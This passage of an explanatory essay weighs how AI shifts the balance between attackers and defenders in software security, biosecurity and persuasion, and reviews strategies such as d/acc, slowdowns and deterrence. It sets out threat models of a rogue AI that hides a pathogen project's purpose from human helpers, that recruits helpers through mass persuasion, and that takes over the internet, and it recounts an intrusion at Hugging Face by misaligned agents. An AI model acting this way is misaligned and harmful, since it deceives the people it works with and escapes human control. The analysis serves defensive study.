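Publishing a repair also increases the risk to anyone who doesn't install it. Suppose attackers could find only half of the flaws by themselves. If the maker repairs 99% of the flaws and the user installs 80% of the repairs, those attackers could use about 104 flaws. But attackers can also use AI to learn about flaws from the published repairs, which would let them use all 198 flaws whose repairs the user hasn't installed, plus about five that the maker missed, or 203 in total. Attackers who are only moderately good at finding flaws would then be nearly as dangerous as the attackers in the table, who find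 99%.

Old repairs matter as well as new ones. Talos found that more than a third of the flaws attackers were exploiting dated from 2025 or earlier. Large organisations often have a good reason to test a repair before installing it, because it can break the system it is meant to protect, as Chismon's argument about live systems suggests. But attackers may strike before the tests are finished.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

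A software maker could avoid much of this race by proving that its program has no flaws of a given kind. Suppose a program copies people's names into a space with room for 100 letters. A tester can try thousands of names and might still miss one that overflows the space. A proof would show that the copying never goes past the hundredth letter, even for names that nobody has thought of.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

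The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs, the instructions that a chip runs. Each one was a claim that the program would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Claude then wrote the proofs. Testing could not have covered every case, because there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size.

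The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to trust Claude, because a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an AI's tendency to make things up is harmless here, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

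Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, and Claude wrote repairs for them. In those cases the proof applies to the repaired program, so anyone running the older version gets no protection from it until they update.

The proofs also have limits that an attacker could look for. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and Claude could not prove every statement it attempted. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover a 100-megabyte video file, a fault in the chip, or an employee who gives away a password.

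The proofs also describe programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip much less common than the x86 chips in most personal computers and servers. This gap may be closing. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on an x86 chip, which Leip believes is the first to be published.

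It is harder to make sure that a proof is about the right thing. A bank's login page that has been proven never to crash could still let anyone into any account, because admitting the wrong person isn't a crash. Similarly, a proof that an encryption program handles memory safely would not have revealed the mathematical weaknesses that AI companies announced in December. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but is still not confident in a system just because it has been formally verified.

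*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why software has rarely been formally verified: the tools don't exist for some older programming languages, the work is expensive, and people may not adopt the verified code. AI has made the work much less expensive and could help build the missing tools, but it can't make factory operators replace a working control system with a verified one.

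Proofs are still the most promising way to protect many undefended points, at least in software. Like Rust, they remove the need to find each memory error before an attacker does, and even an attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching for such errors in the code the proof covers.

### Who gets the protection

Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) describes how AI might eventually give defenders the advantage. He expects people to ask AI for small programs when they need them and perhaps delete them afterwards. An attacker would usually have no copy of such a program to study, and a flaw in a program that exists for one afternoon is of little use. For longer-lived software, AI could find and repair flaws before release. In the most optimistic version, AI agents would continuously search whole networks for flaws and repair them, and one agent's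 discovery would quickly protect everyone using the same software.

Schneier presents this as speculation and lists what would have to go right. AI would have to become much better at writing secure code, because the programs it wrote at the time were generally full of flaws. It would also have to write repairs that customers could trust and install quickly. Attackers would have to be unable to manipulate the defensive AI, a problem Schneier thinks may never be solved. The law would also have to change, because software companies now control when customers get repairs.

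Some of the evidence since April supports him. Talos reports that AI has been finding familiar types of flaws in decades of old code and has not found a new type. Its researchers expect the surge in discoveries to end once AI has worked through the old code and makers use AI to check new code before release. They compare it with a type of flaw that researchers recognised in 2000. Discoveries of that type rose until 2005 and then declined. This would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that defence recovers once both sides search thoroughly enough. But finding flaws is not enough, because those in open-source software are being repaired slowly.

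Defenders also have unequal resources. A large AI company has specialists, its own monitoring tools and early access to the best models. A three-person start-up, a school or a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software has none of these. If AI makes both attackers and the best-equipped defenders several times more effective, the two changes may roughly cancel out for the large company, but everyone else faces better attackers with the old defences.

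Suppose there are 1,000 organisations and attackers break into 5% of them each year. AI then triples attackers' chance of success, except against organisations with defensive AI, where the chance stays at 5%. If only 100 organisations have defensive AI, break-ins rise from 50 to 140 a year. If 900 have it, break-ins rise only to 60. The defensive AI is equally good in both cases. The difference could be larger in practice, because attackers who fail against protected organisations may turn to the others.

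In Schneier's favour, an organisation can benefit from someone else's advanced AI without having its own. When Apple uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its phones, everyone who installs the update gets the repair, including the volunteer and the school. Giving early access to the makers of the most widely used software therefore protects far more people than those who work at the partner companies. Anthropic has also offered free scanning to open-source projects that ask for it, but this helps only those with time to deal with the results.

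But shared repairs can't reach everything. A school may have bought a program that its maker no longer supports, connected two safe programs in an unsafe way, or left a default password in place, and nobody at Apple or Microsoft will notice these problems. Schneier acknowledges that many internet-connected devices have no security team and that some can't receive updates. For these he suggests AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the device. This would be useful, but it would have to work every time.

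Schneier also expects attackers to target the people who use software as the software improves. A clerk who answers the phone at a small hospital can still be fooled by a cloned voice, even if the hospital installs its updates quickly.

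## Engineered disease and mass persuasion

Attackers who find software harder to break into can target the people who use it instead. Bodies and minds are much harder to repair than code, and a death can't be reversed the way a hospital's lost records can be restored from a backup. When a phone maker fixes a flaw, it tests the repair on spare phones and sends the same file to every customer. A vaccine maker has no copy of the human immune system to test on, so it has to find volunteers and wait to see whether they stay well. It also has to make a dose for each person and persuade people to take it.

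Another reason minds are hard to protect is that manipulators exploit people's ability to change their minds when they hear what sounds like a good argument. People need that ability to learn from a doctor or to notice that they were wrong, whereas a software flaw serves no useful purpose and its maker loses nothing by removing it. A defence against persuasion therefore has to stop manipulation without stopping everything else that changes people's minds.

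### The race between an epidemic and a vaccine

Governments and vaccine developers have set an international target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new epidemic threat. Suppose doctors recognise a new disease when 100 people have it, and each of them infects two others about a week later. Cases then double every week, and after 100 days there are

100 × 2^(100/7),

or about two million. The vaccine still has to reach people. If that took another six weeks and the disease kept spreading at the same rate, there would be 128 million cases. Real epidemics usually slow down sooner, because people stay at home or become immune, but by then many people have already fallen ill.

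The table shows how various improvements would change the number of cases on the day the vaccine is ready.

| Improvement | Cases when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 2 million |
| Doctors recognise the disease two weeks earlier, at 25 cases | 500,000 |
| The vaccine takes 70 days instead of 100 | 100,000 |
| Each person infects 30% fewer others | 12,000 |
| A 70-day vaccine and 30% fewer infections | 2,900 |

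In this example, slowing the spread by 30% helps more than making the vaccine 30% faster, because the reduction compounds with each round of infection. If each case led to fewer than one new case on average, the outbreak would shrink without any vaccine.

An attacker has no such deadline and can prepare a pathogen in secret for years, while defenders can't begin a vaccine against it until they have seen it. AI could still help defenders a great deal. If it halved the time to 50 days, there would be only about 14,000 cases when the vaccine was ready. But if AI also helped the attacker make a disease whose cases doubled twice as fast, there would again be two million.

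Faster vaccine design may also save less time than expected. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. Britain didn't authorise the first fully tested Covid vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, until that December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between, and AI can't speed up the immune responses of trial volunteers.

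### Who would release a pathogen

Fear of infection helps to restrain human attackers, but it would not restrain a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Bengio adds that even human attackers with a cure couldn't rely on it, because the pathogen would mutate as it spread.

This argument about motive shows that a rogue AI might lack a restraint that has protected people so far, but not that the AI could make a pathogen. The AI would need a laboratory and a person or robot to do the physical work. Human helpers would share the usual fear of infection unless the AI hid the purpose of the work from them.

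### How much AI helps each side in biology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. Many of the AI abilities it describes are dual use. One model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Specialised AI tools for biology are less well protected. In one survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

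Bengio and colleagues don't say which side will gain more. They expect AI that helps detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs to be an important protection, especially because current safeguards are limited. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* gives examples of what this work could involve. Researchers can design proteins that capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, or that attach to a virus and might serve as a treatment. Some groups have already designed proteins that attach to the influenza and Covid viruses. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, warn that combining AI with automated experiments speeds up such research but also creates new risks.

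AI may help attackers less than written tests suggest, because a person who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real danger.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

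Only nine people succeeded, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but the models may still have helped a little.

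AI helped more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got more than 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% without it. One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't easily teach.

But that explanation is incomplete. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the chat records from the laboratory trial and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial may understate what a novice could do now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security measure.

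A trial of novices is also weak evidence about attackers with training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five worrying cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which scientists used its model Claude for biological research. Trained scientists already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so correct advice on the remaining problems could help them more.

### How defenders found a gap in DNA screening

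Laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. Before filling an order, most of these companies use software to compare it with the genetic sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could redesign a known toxin so that the software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

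*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) examines whether the screening software that DNA companies use would flag AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. The researchers used freely available AI tools to produce thousands of altered versions, and estimated by computer which were most likely to keep working. The software did not flag the first versions they tested, and in the wider test not all of the screening tools could detect such designs reliably.

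The team handled the gap much as security researchers handle a zero-day, first telling the people who could help fix it and keeping the most dangerous details private. The makers of the screening tools then wrote and installed patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work.

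Some of the missed 3% of designs might not work in reality, because they were assessed only by computer. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that still work and get past the repaired software. But 97% is an average over several screening tools, and a DNA company that uses a weaker one has less protection.

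In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (July 2026) tested four repaired tools on orders that were even harder to recognise. Two worked well without further changes. Another missed too many dangerous orders and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. A false alarm may force a company to delay a medical researcher's order while someone investigates it.

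The repaired software still mainly looks for resemblance to known dangers. Wittmann and colleagues expect it to fail if AI can design working proteins that hardly resemble anything in nature, which current design tools seem largely unable to do. The obvious remedy is software that predicts what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles, which is the subject of *Beyond sequence similarity*. No such software is ready for everyday use, so defenders are relying on attackers' tools not improving too soon.

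The project is still a clear case of defenders finding a gap before anyone was known to have used it. They had advantages that a doctor facing a new disease would lack. They could create the threat safely on a computer and test the repair on thousands of examples within days. The repair had to reach only the DNA companies, whereas a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. However, the repair has no effect at a company that doesn't screen its orders, or on a pathogen that someone has already released.

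### Protections against an unknown disease

Some defences against disease depend on recognising the pathogen and others do not. AI is most useful for the kind that does.

| Defence | What AI adds | Does it work against an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring genetic material in sewage or patients' samples | It can sort through far more data than people could | Yes, if the pathogen is in the samples and somebody acts on the warning |
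| New vaccines and drugs | It speeds up design, but less so testing and manufacturing | Only after scientists have identified it |
| Stockpiles of existing vaccines and drugs | Little | Only if it is similar enough to a known one |
| Air filtration | Nothing essential | Yes, if it spreads through the air |
| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Nothing essential | Usually, if it spreads through the air |
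| Well-fitting masks, and stockpiles of them | Nothing essential | Yes, if it spreads through the air and people wear them |

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise particular features of a pathogen, so it may fail against a pathogen with different ones. Air filters don't depend on such features, and neither does ultraviolet light, which damages the genetic material that germs need to multiply. Both therefore work on the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows what the disease is.

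Suppose a country installs good air filters in its schools, offices and shops, and people wear masks there. Together these prevent three-quarters of the infections in those places, but none at home, where half of all infections would normally happen. If each patient would otherwise have infected two people, they now infect 1.25 on average. The outbreak still grows, but after 100 days there are about 2,400 cases instead of two million. A vaccine that arrived then could still protect nearly everybody.

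These measures have to be in place beforehand. A hospital with 1,000 staff on duty each day needs 200,000 masks to last 100 days if each person uses two a day. Bengio and colleagues suggest both reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work on many viruses. Such drugs could also help against some diseases that don't spread through the air.

Faster detection makes all these defences more valuable, because people are more willing to wear masks or stay at home once they know of a danger. A country with both AI monitoring and clean indoor air would be much safer than one that relied on designing a vaccine in time.

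### What AI persuasion can do

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

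| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

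The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can produce. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A website could remove much of the AI's advantage over skilled people by limiting the length and speed of messages, without judging whether they were true. But even with these limits, the AI would be as persuasive as a champion debater, and it could talk to millions of people at once.

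When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and getting that agreement is a large part of the difficulty for a persuader. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for their own purposes, with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the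 end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden persuasion's effect was equivalent to about 1 percentage point, small enough to be due to chance, and the conversation's effect to about 21 points.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Those who saw it still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose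 customers.

The results of the two experiments are consistent. If a campaign could get one person in 20 to have an open conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, overall support would move by about 1 point, as much as it did with hidden persuasion. That could decide a close election, but the effect would probably fade, and opponents could use AI too. So far, the evidence better supports the view that AI is a useful tool for campaigners than the view that it is a way to control a population.

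Velez and colleagues studied only one issue, using a deliberately restrained chatbot. They changed its instructions but did not train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. A determined company or a future AI might be more persuasive.

Averages are also a poor measure of the threat from an attacker who needs only a few helpers. If a rogue AI wrote to 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have ten helpers, even though public opinion had hardly changed. One of them might work in a laboratory or have the password to a power company's network.

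### Whether AI can protect people from persuasion

People appear to need help checking facts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. The researchers used an AI system to pick out the claims in each conversation and check them against the web, so conversations can be checked on a large scale. But neither experiment tested whether showing people the results would protect them.

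Fact-checking would probably give only partial protection. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If four were false and a fact-checker removed them all, 33 true claims would remain, and the AI could have chosen them to present only one side. If the fact-checker also wrongly removed 5% of the true claims, people would lose one or two accurate facts per conversation, on average. A fact-checker based on the same model as the persuader might also share its mistakes.

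A conversation with a defensive AI may work better than a warning label. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But other research has found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who controls the AI. Research has not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Teaching people about AI may help, according to work by Reed Orchinik and David Rand that Velez and colleagues also cite.

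A filter that blocks persuasive messages would go further, but it would also restrict people's autonomy more. It would have to decide which arguments someone may hear, and an honest argument for a new tax can look much like a manipulative one. A government or company that controlled everyone's filter could hide its critics' best arguments, and users might never find out. The weak effect of hidden persuasion in the basic income experiment does little to reduce this concern, because a filter could act on everything people read instead of waiting for a suitable moment in a chat.

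The loss of autonomy is smaller if people choose their own filter, can see what it has blocked and can switch it off. A fact-checker that adds a note beside a claim interferes less than one that deletes the claim. But voluntary protection does nothing for people who don't turn it on, and they may be the ones who most need it. Compulsory protection would cover more people, but it would also give more power to whoever runs it. Compulsion seems hard to justify for ordinary political arguments while their measured effects are so small and short-lived. The case is stronger for fraud, because an email filter can block a fake bank's messages without restricting anyone's political choices.

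Outside checks on chatbots are less intrusive. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users soon noticed. Subtler changes would be harder for any one user to spot. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. This would protect users without anyone reading or filtering their conversations, but it wouldn't cover a propagandist who runs an open model privately.

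Organisations can also protect important actions without controlling what people believe. A bank can require its clerks to call customers back on a known number before moving a large sum, and a laboratory can require two people to approve the release of a dangerous sample. Even if a very persuasive AI convinced one of the two, it would still need the other's approval.

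## Preventing attacks and surviving them when defence fails

Society could depend less on defensive AI if attacks were rarer and people were ready for the ones that succeed. In the same way, a laboratory depends less on either of two people detecting manipulation if both must approve the release of a sample. Every strategy for making attacks rarer or preparing people for successful ones relies on an assumption that may be false.

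| Strategy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Develop protective technologies first | They exist for every serious kind of attack, and people adopt them in time |
| Keep dangerous models and materials from attackers | Attackers can't get them elsewhere |
| Slow down AI development | The leading developers all slow down, and defenders use the time |
| Threaten to retaliate | Defenders can find the attacker, and the attacker has something to lose |
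| Develop defensive AI in a network of laboratories | The laboratories keep their secrets and stay true to their purpose |
| Let one group stop powerful AI from spreading | The group succeeds without a war and doesn't abuse its power |
| Prepare to recover | Society survives the first successful attack |

### Developing protective technologies first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a strategy called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin claims that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that people should develop these faster than the rest.

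He expects political benefits as well as safety. Switzerland could leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attacking is easy, people tend to hand power to a strong protector, who may never give it back. Similarly, if online services are secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

Buterin divides protection into four domains. Against large physical threats such as war, he thinks sturdy infrastructure is underrated, because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and radiation. Against disease, he wants clean indoor air, early detection and vaccines within a month of an outbreak. Cyber defence covers attacks where nearly everyone agrees who the attacker is, such as a theft from someone's account, while information defence covers cases where people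 disagree about that, such as disputed news. His example of information defence is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum, so that one side can't win by numbers alone.

An air filter fits this strategy well because it can't be used as a weapon, but an AI that finds software flaws is a poor fit, because whether it helps defenders depends on who uses it and how quickly people install the repairs. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify. He is also wary of speeding up weapons development for self-defence, because that assumes the strongest military power will always be on the right side.

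Buterin revised the strategy in *d/acc* (2025). The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said his plan might work if strong AI were half a century away. But if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years later, they argued, people won't have time to build the protections and must also slow down the dangerous technology.

One policy he now supports is legal liability for the damage an AI does. Its users would pay, and so would the companies that build or offer it, because many users couldn't afford to. He also suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company, for example, would then have a financial reason to protect its control systems before anyone attacks them.

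But liability can't make anyone pay more than they have. A company worth $1 billion loses no more from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $1 billion. Buterin also points out that liability doesn't apply to armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

Attackers might keep the advantage in one domain even if most others are well protected. Buterin argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this would not necessarily be fatal, because strong defences in other domains can compensate. For example, cannons defeated castles, but he finds it unclear whether war as a whole favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago.

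Strong defence in one domain can compensate for weak defence in another when an attacker has to succeed in both. If a gang has to hack a laboratory before it can steal a pathogen, securing the laboratory's computers makes the gang less dangerous. But secure computers can't stop a pathogen that someone has already released.

Suppose attacks through biology, software and persuasion each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%. If new protections cut the risk from software and persuasion to 1% each, that chance is still about 12%, nearly all of it from biology. Supporters of d/acc therefore need some other way to hold back attackers in whichever domain is protected last.

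### Keeping dangerous tools from attackers

A developer can keep a dangerous model on its own computers and choose who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This works only until someone else builds a similar model or steals the original. Buterin's rough rule is that people can probably do on a laptop in five years whatever they can do on a supercomputer today. If so, restricting access gives defenders about five years against an attacker with a laptop, and less against one with a large budget.

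Rules about which models to restrict also go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, which the bill would not have covered.

Controls on materials can last longer, because a better AI model doesn't by itself give anyone uranium or a laboratory. The materials for a pathogen are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon. Buterin wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, order the DNA and receive it within five days. Screening DNA orders makes this harder, but a laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer doesn't need to place an order. People who attack software need almost no special materials except computing power.

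Restricting access also gives power to whoever still has it. Bengio warns that if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous AI, the people who control those laboratories could become dangerously powerful. In informal polls on three platforms, Buterin asked whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers may not be typical, but the result suggests that people might accept a delay for everyone more readily than control by a few.

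### Slowing down development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI was already doing more of the work of building its successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand and control. His other reason was the intrusion at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed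 a slower pace.

In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. They would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) says the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible. He also thinks it would be undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

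Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait matters more as AI development speeds up. If a new model takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait adds about 12%, and a 75-day wait adds more than 60%. If AI cut that time to 30 days, the same waits would add 47% and 250%. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait.

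David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the leading companies want to block new competitors. This worry is reasonable for audits, because a $10 million audit is trivial for a company worth $1 trillion but could ruin a start-up. The objection is weaker against a compulsory wait for only the most advanced models, because the wait would mainly slow the companies asking for it. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the leaders'.

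*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's voluntary wait shows that they don't need permission for small steps. But a company that slows down a lot on its own may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support. That support may be slow to come. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act.

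Buterin has a more drastic proposal, which he would support if convinced that liability was not enough. Every new industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. If the bodies stopped signing, the world could lose 90–99% of its AI computing power for a year or two. Because the same signatures would work for every chip, governments would find it hard to exempt their own armies.

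The scheme would not affect chips that people already own, and any one of the three bodies could stop everything by refusing to sign. It could also switch off defensive AI during an attack, unless defenders kept some of it on older or smaller machines.

### Making use of a delay

Amodei thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time to improve alignment.

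The backlog of software repairs shows why time alone may not be enough. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, maintainers repaired another 532 of the flaws reported by Anthropic, or about 100 a month. At that rate, repairing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported new ones. After a one-year slowdown, more than 3,000 would still be unrepaired. But if governments used the year to pay for more programmers and reviewers, and repairs became five times as fast, maintainers could clear the backlog in about nine months.

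People can also waste a delay. If a hospital responds to a two-year delay in the most dangerous attacks by waiting two more years to replace its old infusion pumps, it will be no safer when the attacks come. A slowdown that only careful developers obey could make things worse by letting less careful ones catch up.

Delaying AI also does harm outside security. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay might lead to many deaths. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

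### Threatening retaliation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can restrain one another. A state with the only superintelligent AI might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would want to sabotage any attempt to build one before it succeeded. They could begin with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

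Critics doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states may not know how close their rivals are to success. A better training method can advance a project without any visible change to its data centres, whereas a missile silo is hard to hide. Researchers at RAND have also questioned whether sabotage would work reliably and whether it might lead to escalation. A government could start a war by mistaking an ordinary AI project for a threat, or act too late because it waited for proof.

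Threats of this kind deter governments that are deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. They are much less effective once an AI has escaped, since it may have nothing to lose and no single place to strike. Deterring the people who might build or release such an AI is more promising. For terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping AI chips and dangerous models out of their hands rather than relying on deterrence.

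Defenders also need to know whom to punish. Suppose an attack would earn a gang $10 million and the punishment would cost it $50 million. The threat should deter the gang if it expects more than a 20% chance of being caught. If the chance is only 1%, the punishment would have to cost more than $1 billion, which is probably far more than the gang could lose.

The chance could be very low for an engineered disease because, as Buterin points out, someone can release a virus without anyone being able to tell who made it. AI attacks can also be hard to trace, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A country that retaliated on a guess might attack someone who wasn't involved.

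### A network of defensive laboratories

Bengio proposes that a group of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies develop the defensive AI for his second plan. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories' only purpose would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards.

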